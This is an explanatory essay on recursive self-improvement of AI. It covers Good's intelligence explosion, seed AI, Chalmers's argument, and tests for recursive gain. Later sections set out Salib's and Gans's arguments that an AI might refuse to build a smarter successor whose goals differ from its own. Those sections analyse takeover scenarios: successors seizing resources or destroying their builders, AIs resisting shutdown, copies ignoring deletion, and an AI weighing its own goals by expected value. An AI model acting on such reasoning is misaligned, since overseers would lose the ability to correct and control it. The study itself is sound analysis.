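# Recursive self-improvement of AI: one system, one line of successors, or many

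## What does it mean for an AI to improve itself?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems produce better AI systems, and the gains make the next round of improvement more effective. People usually picture one machine repeatedly making itself smarter. An AI could also build a smarter successor and then either shut down or just leave further research to the successor. Both routes produce a smarter machine, but the second involves at least two AIs, and the newer one may not share the older one's aims.

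### Good's intelligence explosion

Most later writers start from an argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Irving John Good was a British statistician, and the central passage, which Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, is only a few sentences long. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
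2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines would be ultraintelligent too, so the same reasoning applies to them.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good left step 4 unstated. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

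Step 3 doesn't follow from the definition alone, which guarantees that the machine is a better designer than any human but not that it can design something better than itself. Presumably the argument assumes that because humans managed to build the ultraintelligent machine, a far better designer should be able to build something better still. That seems reasonable, but it would fail if the first such machine were already near the limit of what anyone can build. Step 5 also requires that the gains not shrink too fast from one machine to the next, and the passage gives no argument for that.

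In these steps, one machine designs others rather than rewriting itself. Good likewise writes in his abstract that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". He had already written in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he sketched a path from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, to one with that of the baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it for "a far more economical and larger machine".

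The pattern goes back further, to John von Neumann's work in the late 1940s on automata that assemble other automata, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) discuss in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Von Neumann held that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only make machines less complex than itself. Above that size, each automaton could produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". Here too, the builder and the machine it builds are separate.

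In the 1962 essay, Good worried that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. As a workaround, he suggested letting it improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger".

### What "seed AI" added

The idea of one machine rewriting itself comes more from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" and wrote about the idea in the early 2000s at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The wiki entry *Seed AI* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, defines it as an artificial general intelligence that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach or pass the human level over many rounds of rewriting.

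A seed AI could start improving itself earlier than Good's machine, which must first outdo every human at everything intellectual. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued that once an AI has any intelligence, however primitive, it can use that intelligence to build more. Even a "complete but imbecilic mind" could provide the framework for further development. A seed AI also works on its own code, whereas Good's machine designs another machine.

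Yudkowsky also explained what "recursive" means. The Alignment Forum's entry on recursive self-improvement distinguishes an agent that only gets better from one that gets better at making improvements. Suppose a system starts with a score of 100 on some measure of research ability. If every round of work adds 10 points, its score rises to 110, 120 and 130. If every round adds 10% because a better researcher finds bigger improvements, its score rises to 110, 121 and about 133, and the gap widens with each round.

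The entry also claims that a system of the second kind gets exponentially more from each step than from the step before, which seems too strong. A system might become a better researcher every round while the remaining problems get harder even faster, so that the scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and level off just below 120. Yudkowsky later acknowledged in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that nobody had formally modelled the prospect of smarter agencies producing even smarter ones.

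Yampolskiy (2015) turned the distinction into a scale, which Zhang and colleagues summarise. The lowest level is self-modification, in which a program changes its own code without getting better at anything, as a computer virus might. Weak recursive self-improvement makes a system perform better within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement makes the system better at improving itself.

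Improvement can be recursive even when the improver and the improved are different systems. An AI that trains a better AI researcher than itself makes the next round of research more effective, even if it never changes its own code. So "recursive" fits Good's succession of machines as well as it fits Yudkowsky's seed, though it is doubtful whether the succession counts as "self-improvement".

### What there is to improve

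Current AI systems are built around neural networks, and what a network does depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers. Nobody writes these by hand. A training program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The source code that runs the finished network is short by comparison, and reading it reveals almost nothing about what the network has learned. When Yudkowsky wrote about source code, it was natural to suppose instead that an AI's intelligence would be in its program, where a clever enough program could read and edit it.

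The scaffold is ordinary program code around the network that gives the model its instructions, stores notes for it between tasks, and lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line. With a better scaffold, a model can do noticeably more using the same weights. The system also depends on its training data, which is the text, worked problems and graded attempts used to produce the weights, and on hardware, which limits how large a training run can be and how many copies of the finished model can work at once.

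Each of these can be improved, but some are harder for an AI to change than others. A language model that can program can read and rewrite a scaffold, or clean up a dataset, much as a human engineer would. It cannot edit its weights this way, because they contain no legible instructions. The Alignment Forum's entry on recursive self-improvement predicted that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than systems designed for the purpose. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have complete access to their own workings, or the authority to change them freely. In practice, an AI has to run a training program to get different weights, just as people do.

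### Four routes to a better system

An AI can edit its own code, which for current systems mostly means the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues list several experimental programs that do this, including the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine. If the new code overwrites the old, no older system remains. This is in-place modification in the strict sense, and it comes closest to the seed AI. But a careful programmer saves the old version first, so it can be started again.

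The case is less clear when an AI's own weights are trained further. A model might write practice problems for itself, pick out its better answers, and continue training on those. This produces new weights in the same layout. The older system remains only if someone kept a file of the earlier weights, in which case the two can run side by side. The pair can then be accurately described either as one AI that has had more training or as two AIs, the second of which began as a copy of the first.

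Training a new model leaves no such doubt. The builders typically begin from fresh weights, often with a changed design or more data, and the old model stays intact. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which the company gave nine of its Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Mythos Preview, the same set of research sessions that had gone off course and asked each what it would do next. The comparison was possible only because the older models still ran. A company may withdraw an old model later, but building the new one does not require it.

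The remaining route is to run more or faster copies of the system. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) lists extra hardware and faster processing separately from self-improvement among the reasons AIs might go far past the human level. This separation is sensible because the copies have the same weights and scaffold as the original, so there is no newer system alongside an older one.

A thousand copies that divide up a research problem and share their findings could get results that one copy couldn't in the same time, and someone might reasonably call the group a better system. I. J. Good wrote in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

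Improvements made by one route can also help with another. For example, many copies of a model, working in an improved scaffold, could run the experiments used to decide how to train the next model.

### Four shapes a history can take

A route describes a single step of improvement. Many steps together form a shape, and three generations are enough to tell the shapes apart.

| Shape | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
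|---|---|---|---|
| One system that changes | A | A rewrites itself | A rewrites itself again |
| Chain | A | A builds B | B builds C |
| Branching tree | A | A builds B1 and B2 | B1 builds C1 and C2; B2 builds C3 |
| Network | A | A builds B1 and B2 | B1 and B2 merge into C, or B1 builds C with training data from B2 |

In a chain, each system has exactly one successor. A and B may still exist when C arrives, perhaps switched off in storage or perhaps running and doing other work. A lineage is a sequence of systems, each derived from the one before, so a chain has a single lineage and a tree has several. The branches of a tree develop separately. Once they start to exchange things, the tree becomes a network. The exchange can be slight, as when one line of models trains on text that another line produced, or total. Good imagined a total exchange in 1962. He thought that if America and Russia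 built the first two machines, the two would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine.

A thousand identical copies of B are a single entry in the table. A new branch begins only when some of them change in ways that the others do not.

The same route to self-improvement can produce different shapes. Training new models gives a chain if every model leads to one successor, and a tree if some lead to several. Editing a system's code gives one changing system if each version overwrites the last, and a tree if the experimenters keep an archive of all earlier versions, any of which may become the parent of the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses such an archive. The shape also depends on how much of the industry one considers. A company that releases one model after another may have a chain, but the industry as a whole looks much more like a network, because companies read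 each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

### A current definition

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This is closer to Good's idea than to the seed AI, because the AI works on another system. It is stricter than the definition at the head of this section because it requires full autonomy. That rules out present practice at Anthropic, where people still choose most of the research goals, even though Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. It is also looser, because it does not require the successor to be any better at building successors, so autonomously building a single successor would satisfy it.

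Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic returns to the older picture. It suggests that future versions of Claude could be "continuously improved by Claude itself", which sounds like one system that changes. But "Claude" is the name of a series of models, so the sentence could be true even if no single model ever improved itself. A reader who thinks the name refers to one system will picture a seed AI instead of the chain of models Anthropic has described.

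No company had disclosed a fully autonomous loop of this kind by early October 2026. Anthropic said in June, "We are not there yet", and Zhang and colleagues wrote in July that no deployed system had convincingly achieved strong recursive self-improvement.

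## If an AI builds a smarter successor and then stops, does improvement continue?

Improvement can continue if the successor builds something better still. No machine has to act more than once. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, so "recursive auto-improvement" would be an equally good name.

### Three senses of "stops"

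An AI could stop in any of three senses, or in all three within a week. It might make no further improvements but carry on with other work, as an older model may keep answering customers' questions after a newer one comes out. Its operators might switch it off or retire it. Or it might hand the work of improvement to its successor, along with the computers, records and permissions needed for it.

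Suppose A builds B, B builds C, C builds D, and each builder stops as soon as its successor works. That makes three rounds of improvement, one by each builder. The kind of stopping doesn't matter, because each builder has already made its whole contribution by then. A family can likewise last for centuries even though every member eventually stops having children and dies.

How A stopped matters more if B turns out to be defective. If A has only moved on to other work, it can try again. If the operators switched A off but kept its weights, they can restart it. If they deleted the weights, the line ends unless people step in. A handover can also fail, because even a brilliant B can't train C without access to a data centre.

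All of this assumes that the AI stops after building its successor. If it stops before then, the line of successors ends. It might stop early because of doubts about the successor's goals, for example.

### What the successor must inherit

The successor needs the ability to build a better system, and either a disposition to do it or an instruction to.

The ability to build a better successor depends on more than intelligence. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes each generation of a self-improving robot as a package of weights, a scaffold, an improvement procedure and a store of past experience. In each round the robot performs tasks, adds the records to the store, and applies the procedure to the whole package, including the procedure itself. A change counts as inherited only if it outlasts the episode that produced it and later generations start from it.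 So robot A might discover a better way of training robots, use it to make B, and fail to pass the method on. B would be a better robot, but it would start from the old method when it tried to build C.

A builder must also be able to tell a better system from a worse one, or it will pass on defects along with improvements. Yang, who spoke to Der Spiegel (2026), says AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results, and developers have to check its code line by line.

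Yang's other reason for doubt is that people still decide which part of the code today's models should improve. A truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into smaller tasks by itself.

An AI could train its successor to build a better AI, but each successor would then have to train the next one to do the same, and a single omission would end the line. An ordinary goal might also be enough to keep the line going. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) considers an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. A better AI that made them more efficiently would serve that goal. Any successor with the same goal would have the same reason to build another, so nobody would need to pass on a separate instruction to improve.

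People can also instruct each new system to build its successor, which is roughly what AI companies do now. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Because the developers wanted a next generation, the models didn't need a goal of creating one.

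### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's few sentences into an explicit argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows, with every step qualified by the words "absent defeaters":

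1. Someone will create AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will arrive too, again on a scale of centuries.

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

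For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so deliberate designers should manage it faster. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible because, as he points out, having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But he expects machine learning, which companies use to produce today's leading systems, to be extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training.

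For the third premise, let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. One system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if the difference is at least δ. Chalmers assumes that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can build something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could build. Since AI₀ built AI₁, AI₁ can build an AI₂ that exceeds AI₁ by at least δ. AI₂ can build AI₃ for the same reason, and enough steps of at least δ add up to superintelligence.

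In Chalmers's argument, each machine is built, builds one successor, and could then disappear. But he does require that "every machine in turn does what it is capable of".

### Where the argument can fail

Chalmers thinks the most crucial assumption is the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It would fail if intelligence had an upper limit, or if returns diminished so that a 10% increase in one generation yielded only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after.

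B could also be more intelligent than A, beating it at mathematics, law and persuasion, and still be no better at building AIs. Chalmers responds by replacing general intelligence in the argument with any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can create still better programmers. This makes the premise easier to believe, but it also means that programming ability might grow explosively while other abilities lag behind. Chalmers accepts that how closely they are correlated is a substantive question.

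He also weakens the thesis so that it needn't hold for every possible system. It is enough if, for some property φ, people can build an AI+ with φ and any machine with φ can produce a more intelligent machine with φ. The line doesn't have to go on forever either. A hundred steps, say, would be enough if they added up to superintelligence.

These repairs seem reasonable, but they concern only what the machines can do. Even if every machine in a line had φ, the fourth might never build a fifth. Chalmers covers that case with the phrase "absent defeaters", and he doesn't think considerations internal to AI can rule defeaters out.

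The argument also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. He suggests treating δ as a ratio and defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

### A toy calculation for one line

Some invented numbers make the conditions easier to compare. Suppose the first AI is at level 1 on a scale of how good it is at building AIs, and each generation builds exactly one successor.

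| Gain in each generation | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.59 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, halving each time | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.21 | Levels off near 1.21 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, or 10% divided by the generation number | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.33 | No limit |

The middle row uses Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. Every machine in that line builds a smarter successor, so improvement never stops, but the total gain stays below 22%. In the last row, the gains shrink more slowly and the total has no ceiling, but the line needs more than 600 generations to double its starting level.

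Under the definition in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a singularity hypothesis must include the claims that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Continued improvement alone is not enough. Only the top row of the table shows accelerating improvement, where the gain rises from 0.10 in the first generation to about 0.24 in the tenth.

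Faster machines would not necessarily make intelligence grow without limit. Chalmers imagines that each generation is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast as the one before, so the first build takes two years, the next takes one, and the next six months. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four years, and intelligence would pass every finite level, though he notes that physical limits would prevent this. But if the gains in intelligence halved each time, intelligence would reach only about 1.21 times its starting level after the same four years, even though speed grew without limit.

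So far we have assumed that every machine builds a successor. Suppose instead that each does so with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The expected number of further generations is then 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9, and the chance of at least ten is 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

If each success also brings a 10% gain, the median line ends after six generations at a level of about 1.77. A few very long lines raise the mean final level to 10.

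Reaching 100 times human intelligence, Chalmers's example, would take 49 consecutive gains of 10%. If each generation has a 90% chance of building the next, the chance of completing all 49 is only about 0.6%. For an even chance, each generation would need about a 98.6% chance of building the next. The argument therefore depends heavily on the condition "absent defeaters" when the line of successors is long.

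The assumption of independence is probably wrong, though. If A is still running after a failed attempt, it can try again. Two independent attempts, each with a 0.9 chance of success, give a 0.99 chance per generation, which raises the chance of ten generations from 0.35 to about 0.90. That chance would also be 0.90 if willingness to build were inherited, with nine lines in ten always building a successor and the tenth never building one. These figures describe a single line. If several lines ran at once, one could continue after another had ended.

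### Telling a single improvement from a recursive one

If A builds a better B, that is one improvement. Whether it is also the first round of a recursive process depends on how good B is at building successors. Comparing A and B as builders requires giving both the same budget. Otherwise B might do better only because it had ten times as many computers.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines *positive recursive gain* roughly as a successor achieving a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than its producer, or a greater one with the same resources. The producer must also have contributed to the successor, which researchers can check by changing part of the producer and seeing whether the production of the successor changes. The paper calls this recursive improvement when it happens over several generations.

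*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed pair of tests, illustrated with a robot arm that keeps missing a grasp. The *learner* is the part that acquires the skill of grasping. The *learning procedure* determines which attempts the robot collects, how it judges them and how it uses them for training. The *improver* revises the learning procedure, and may be a person, a fixed rule or an AI.

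An improver that repairs many failures may come to understand why some repairs worked. Call the improver I₀ before it gains this knowledge and I₁ afterwards. Give each of them a set of new failures, F, and let it write a learning procedure in response. Then use both procedures to train identical learners on identical budgets, and write J for the score that the trained learner gets. The first test, R1, is:

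J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F))

So the knowledge must make the improver better at improving learners. The second test, R2, concerns whether the better improver can improve itself. Let I₁ revise itself using its new knowledge, and call the result S₁. Then revise the same I₁ again with that knowledge withheld, and call the result S₀. R2 requires:

J(S₁(F)) > J(I₁(F)) and J(S₁(F)) > J(S₀(F))

The comparison with I₁ excludes revisions that change nothing. The comparison with S₀ shows whether the acquired knowledge was responsible for the gain.

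For example, if the trained robot makes 60 successful grasps out of 100 with the procedure from I₀ and 66 with the one from I₁, the improver passes R1. If S₁ then leads to 71 and S₀ to 68, it also passes R2. If S₀ also led to 71, the revision would still have been worthwhile, but the improver would fail R2 because the acquired knowledge would have added nothing to the revision.

A fixed improver can produce better and better robots without passing either test. In their survey, Luo and colleagues found robots whose behaviour and learning procedures had improved, but no physical study that isolated a gain from recursion. Zhou and colleagues also require each updated improvement procedure to beat its predecessor from the same starting point, with the same experience and budget, and the gain must hold across tasks. An independent evaluator scores the results, since a system that judged its own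 changes might learn to satisfy its own standard without getting better. They found no surveyed system that met their definition. Robots are a hard case, however, because every trial takes time and wears out the hardware.

These tests can disagree with the one in *From Grind to Grasp*. Suppose A spends 1,000 hours raising a system's score from 100 to 110, and the improved system is B. Given the original system and another 1,000 hours, B would have raised the score to 115, so B is the better improver from the same starting point. But B actually starts from 110, where the easy improvements are gone, and reaches only 113 in 1,000 hours. B adds 3 points where A added 10, so there is no positive recursive gain. Recursion in Zhou and colleagues' sense can therefore occur even when improvement levels off, as it does in the toy calculation. The size of the next step matters more for predicting whether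 a line of successors will keep improving than how well each system improves the same starting system.

*The Last AI Built by Humans* (September 2026), a preprint by Duan, Liu and colleagues, ranks AI systems on five levels of self-improvement and distinguishes two kinds of recursion. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes the lower levels as largely human-led and notes that the paper has not been peer reviewed. At the top level, according to the summary in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), recursion is *structural* when a system changes its own improvement mechanism and later versions inherit and reuse the change. It is *effective* when the successors are demonstrably better under comparable budgets and independent assessment. A system could rewrite its improvement code and pass on every rewrite without getting better at improving anything.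 Its recursion would then be purely structural. Duan and colleagues leave open whether effective gains accumulate reliably over generations, which a long line of successors would need.

It can also be hard to tell from a higher score what has improved. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, compared two ways of repairing a small program with seven logic gates. Each gate can be AND, OR or XOR, so there are 3⁷, or 2,187, possible programs. One method tried them in a fixed order and needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average. The other remembered the errors that the checker reported, skipped every program that would repeat one, and needed about 10. Both methods could reach only the same 2,187 programs. When Lu allowed changes to only four of the gates, neither could reach more than 81. A line of successors that only got faster at this kind of search would need less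 work in each generation but would never find a program outside the set.

Companies' reports on their own progress usually measure something other than recursive improvement. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in September 2026, meaning that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that greater AI participation doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained recursive improvement. The company's staff, computers and data may also improve between one model and the next, and Luo and colleagues do not count an outside designer's growing expertise as recursion by the system. To isolate Claude's contribution, Anthropic could give an older and a newer Claude the same staff, computing budget and starting model, and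 compare the successors that each helped to build.

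## Why might an AI decline to build a smarter successor?

An AI might decline because a smarter successor with different goals could take its resources or destroy it. Chalmers listed disinclination among the "defeaters" that could stop a line of machines from building smarter successors. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024, first posted in 2023), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most AIs capable of improving themselves would be disinclined to do it. He takes the standard argument that advanced AI threatens humans and applies it to an AI that could build a better one, which would be threatened by its successor in the same way.

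The standard argument has three premises. The first is that alignment, or making an AI pursue the aims its builder intends, is hard. The second, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that any level of ability can go with any goal, so a smarter system won't necessarily have better goals. The third, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that some subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. A very capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to resist shutdown and compete with people for resources.

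None of these premises mentions who built the system, so Salib puts an AI in the builder's place. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A system more capable than its builder may have goals that conflict with the builder's.
2. If it does, it will tend to take resources the builder needs and prevent the builder from interfering.
3. Ruling out such a conflict is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.
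4. So an AI that understands this won't build a more capable system until it knows how to align one.

A more capable AI could achieve almost any goal better, so people who worry about AI usually count self-improvement among the convergent subgoals. But greater capability serves an AI's goal only if the improved system still has that goal. Salib writes of AIs "fearing" and "wanting" things, but he says readers can take these words as metaphors, because his argument only requires AIs to act as if they had these attitudes.

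Step 3 is the most doubtful. Salib goes through several cases to argue that an AI mostly lacks the advantages it might seem to have in aligning a copy or a modified version of itself.

### From a different goal to faster hardware

An AI that builds a smarter successor could face the same danger that humans face in the usual story about AI. In the simplest case, an AI that makes paper clips (AI1) builds a more powerful AI (AI2) to collect the world's steel. AI2 starts dismantling AI1's hardware because it contains steel. When AI1 tries to switch AI2 off, AI2 destroys AI1.

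AI1 could instead give AI2 a copy of its own goal. People can't do this, because nobody can write down everything humans value, but an AI has an *objective function*, the formula that scores its behaviour during training. Salib grants that AI1 might be able to read and copy this formula. But if the formula counts only the paper clips that AI1 makes, the copy will count only those that AI2 makes. AI2 would then be a more capable competitor that could raise its score by taking AI1's steel.

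Salib concedes in a footnote that this rivalry disappears if both systems get credit for every paper clip in the universe. A simple, impersonal goal might therefore be easy to pass on. That would be bad news, because a paper clip maker could improve itself freely while an AI with values as complicated as human ones hesitated.

In Salib's next case, AI1 and AI2 share one objective function, so the same code on the same hardware gives both the same score. This is true whether they exist side by side or AI1 retrains itself and becomes AI2. Salib thinks their goals could still differ because of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an AI learns to pursue something that accompanied a high score in training, rather than what the score was meant to measure.

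He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

The same problem could arise with an AI that makes paper clips. Suppose AI1's training rewarded it for making paper clips, and it always made them by bending metal. It may have come to value bending metal into that shape rather than paper clips as such. AI1 then trains AI2 with the same objective function. AI2 discovers that casting paper clips is faster, gets high scores for it, and comes to value casting. AI2 is an improvement by that objective function, because it makes more paper clips. But AI1 values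 bending, and AI2 will use the metal for casting, so AI1 would have done better not to build AI2.

AI1 can't simply copy its learned goal into AI2 either, because that goal is spread across its weights. It would first have to solve *interpretability*, the problem of working out from the weights what a network has learned. People face the same problem when they try to align AI.

Salib expects misgeneralisation to be the normal outcome for highly capable systems. Many goals correlate with the intended one during training, so an AI will probably learn one of those first and build on it. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but people can plan a morning around food much more easily than around how many descendants they will have. Finally, developers discard systems that openly pursue the score itself, for example by tampering with the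 program that records it.

AI1's goal therefore probably differs from its objective function, but AI1 has a problem only if AI2's goal differs from its own. The chest experiment doesn't show that a second AI with similar training would go wrong differently from the first. If AI2 learned from much the same data, it might come to value bending too. Salib answers that AI2 must be free to find new strategies, or there would be no point in building it. That seems right for large improvements but less convincing for small ones.

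AI1 could also grade AI2's work itself and give high marks only for bending. It wouldn't have to decode its own weights to do this, and it would be training AI2 towards the right goal. AI2 might still learn something slightly different from what the marks rewarded, so some risk would remain.

Another proposal is that AI1 should modify itself in small steps, check its goals after each one, and restore a backup if they have changed. Salib replied on the Alignment Forum that an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones. But AI1 could make the changes to a copy instead, and decide for itself whether to keep the result. This would work as long as the copy wasn't clever enough to hide what it valued. Salib's argument doesn't depend on whether the modified system would still be the same AI.

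Exact copies need no training, so they begin with the same learned goals as AI1. Salib mainly worries that those goals may refer to whichever AI holds them. If AI1 wants to maximise the metal that it bends itself, each copy will want the same for itself, so making a million copies will give AI1 a million rivals. He expects such goals to be common, since training usually has to reward an AI for what it does itself. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members intended, as governments and companies do. One commenter on Salib's forum version suggested deleting every copy after a short period or at the end of its task, and forbidding copies of copies. This would limit how far their goals could drift apart, though the copies might not comply.

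The last case is faster hardware, which Salib accepts is relatively low-risk. An AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, so people would have a good chance of noticing. He adds that running much faster could itself change an AI's priorities. A simulated human brain running at enormous speed would solve problems differently from the original and find the slow physical world hard to deal with. A millionfold speed-up might have these effects, but they seem an unlikely reason for an AI to refuse to run twice as fast.

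Other commenters raised better processors, better models of the world, and narrow AIs that act as tools. petersalib agreed that some upgrades carry less risk, but thought them less likely to transform an AI's abilities. He suggested defining self-improvement, for this argument, as improvement that could plausibly change a model's goals in unplanned ways. Under that definition, he is claiming that an AI will avoid changes that endanger its goals, which is much easier to accept. That claim leaves open how far an AI could get with safer changes. Many copies of an AI on faster chips could do a great deal of research, including on how to align a successor.

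### Gans's model of a paper clip AI

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, had reached a related conclusion earlier, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The AI in his model would build some successors and refuse to build others. The paper clip AI that would welcome a more efficient successor also comes from this work.

Gans's model is a "jungle economy", an idea from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein. It has no law or trade, and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without losing anything. Each person has a strength *s* from 0 to 1, and *f(s)* gives the resources that belong to people of strength *s*. The AI starts with no resources and a strength of 0, and wants resources only for making paper clips.

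Suppose first that the AI can simply buy strength, and that reaching strength *y* costs *c(y)*. It can then take everything that people weaker than *y* own, so it chooses *y* to maximise what is left after paying for its strength:

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

If *f(s)*, the gain from a little more strength, is greater than its cost, *c′(s)*, at every level of *s*, the AI goes all the way to *y* = 1 and takes everything. This also requires the AI to cover the cost of each step from what it has already taken, so the first step has to be free.

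How much the AI takes depends on how many resources it must spend to become stronger, as an invented example shows. Let *f(s)* = 1 everywhere, so that people own one unit of resources in total. If *c(y)* = *y*²/4, the AI takes the whole unit, spends a quarter of it on strength, and has 0.75 left for paper clips. If strength requires four times as many resources, so that *c(y)* = *y*², the AI stops at *y* = 0.5. It takes half a unit, spends 0.25 and keeps 0.25, while the stronger half of the population loses nothing.

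Gans then drops the assumption that the AI can buy strength for itself, and assumes instead that:

- **A1:** an AI can only improve itself by employing one or more other AIs with targeted goals.
- **A2:** improving power requires capabilities for accumulating power. Together with A1, this means switching on an AI that specialises in power.

He defends A1 by appealing to the division of labour. An AI that works only on turning wood into metal, say, should get better at it faster than one that also runs a paper clip factory.

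An agent, whether human or AI, has a *control problem* if it switches on an AI that is stronger than the agent, has different interests, and wants more resources than the agent and everyone weaker than the agent hold combined. The agent will then lose everything it has.

If a paper clip AI with no strength switches on a power specialist, an AI whose only goal is to accumulate power, the specialist will put all its resources into that goal, including any it can take from the paper clip AI. The paper clip AI will then make no paper clips, whereas it would have made some with the specialist off, so it doesn't switch the specialist on. The paper's main result is that the same reasoning applies to every AI that isn't itself a power specialist.

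The paper clip AI can withhold resources from a research specialist, which lacks the strength to take them. The research specialist also won't switch on a power specialist, for the same reason the paper clip AI won't. The paper clip AI can therefore build better and better researchers. If the model is right, a line of increasingly intelligent successors could continue while every member refused to create anything that could take resources by force. People would keep what they own, and the AIs would have to trade for what they needed.

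But research ability is hard to separate from power. Gans (2018), in *AI and the paperclip problem*, counts the ability to persuade people as a form of power. A research AI that knew enough about people or computer security could probably take resources even if no one had built it to do so. If so, the paper clip AI has as much reason to fear a brilliant researcher as an AI built to gain power. It must either refuse to build either one, as Salib would expect, or build the researcher and accept the risk.

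Gans raises two further objections in the original paper. One is that the paper clip AI might give the power specialist the goal of acquiring resources and handing them over. He replies that the specialist could never be sure its job was finished. Since shutting down is irreversible, it might keep accumulating power in case more was needed, using metal the paper clip AI wanted. This is possible, but it assumes that the paper clip AI can't design a specialist that stops when it is nearly sure.

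Gans takes the other objection more seriously. If an AI can improve without employing a separate AI, and can commit its later self to its original goal, then A1 is false and the AI can gain strength after all. Gans says the paper can't settle whether this is possible. Salib calls both A1 and the assumption that an AI can't solve alignment "highly debatable", and tries to do without them. He replaces A1 with the argument that an AI faces the same danger in retraining itself as in building another AI. He also allows that an AI may eventually solve alignment, which makes the timing important.

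### How sure would the AI have to be?

In Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), a blog account of the model, the paper clip AI has to be 100 percent certain that it can overcome the control problem. That standard seems too high, because an AI that cares only about results should accept some risk if the gain is large enough.

Suppose AI1 expects to bend 100 tonnes of metal if it builds nothing. If it builds a successor, it expects them to bend 1,000 tonnes in total if the successor shares its goal, and none otherwise. If *p* is the probability that the successor shares its goal, building gives an expected 1,000*p* tonnes. This is more than 100 whenever *p* is above 10%, so an AI could have good reason to build a successor even if it thought alignment would probably fail.

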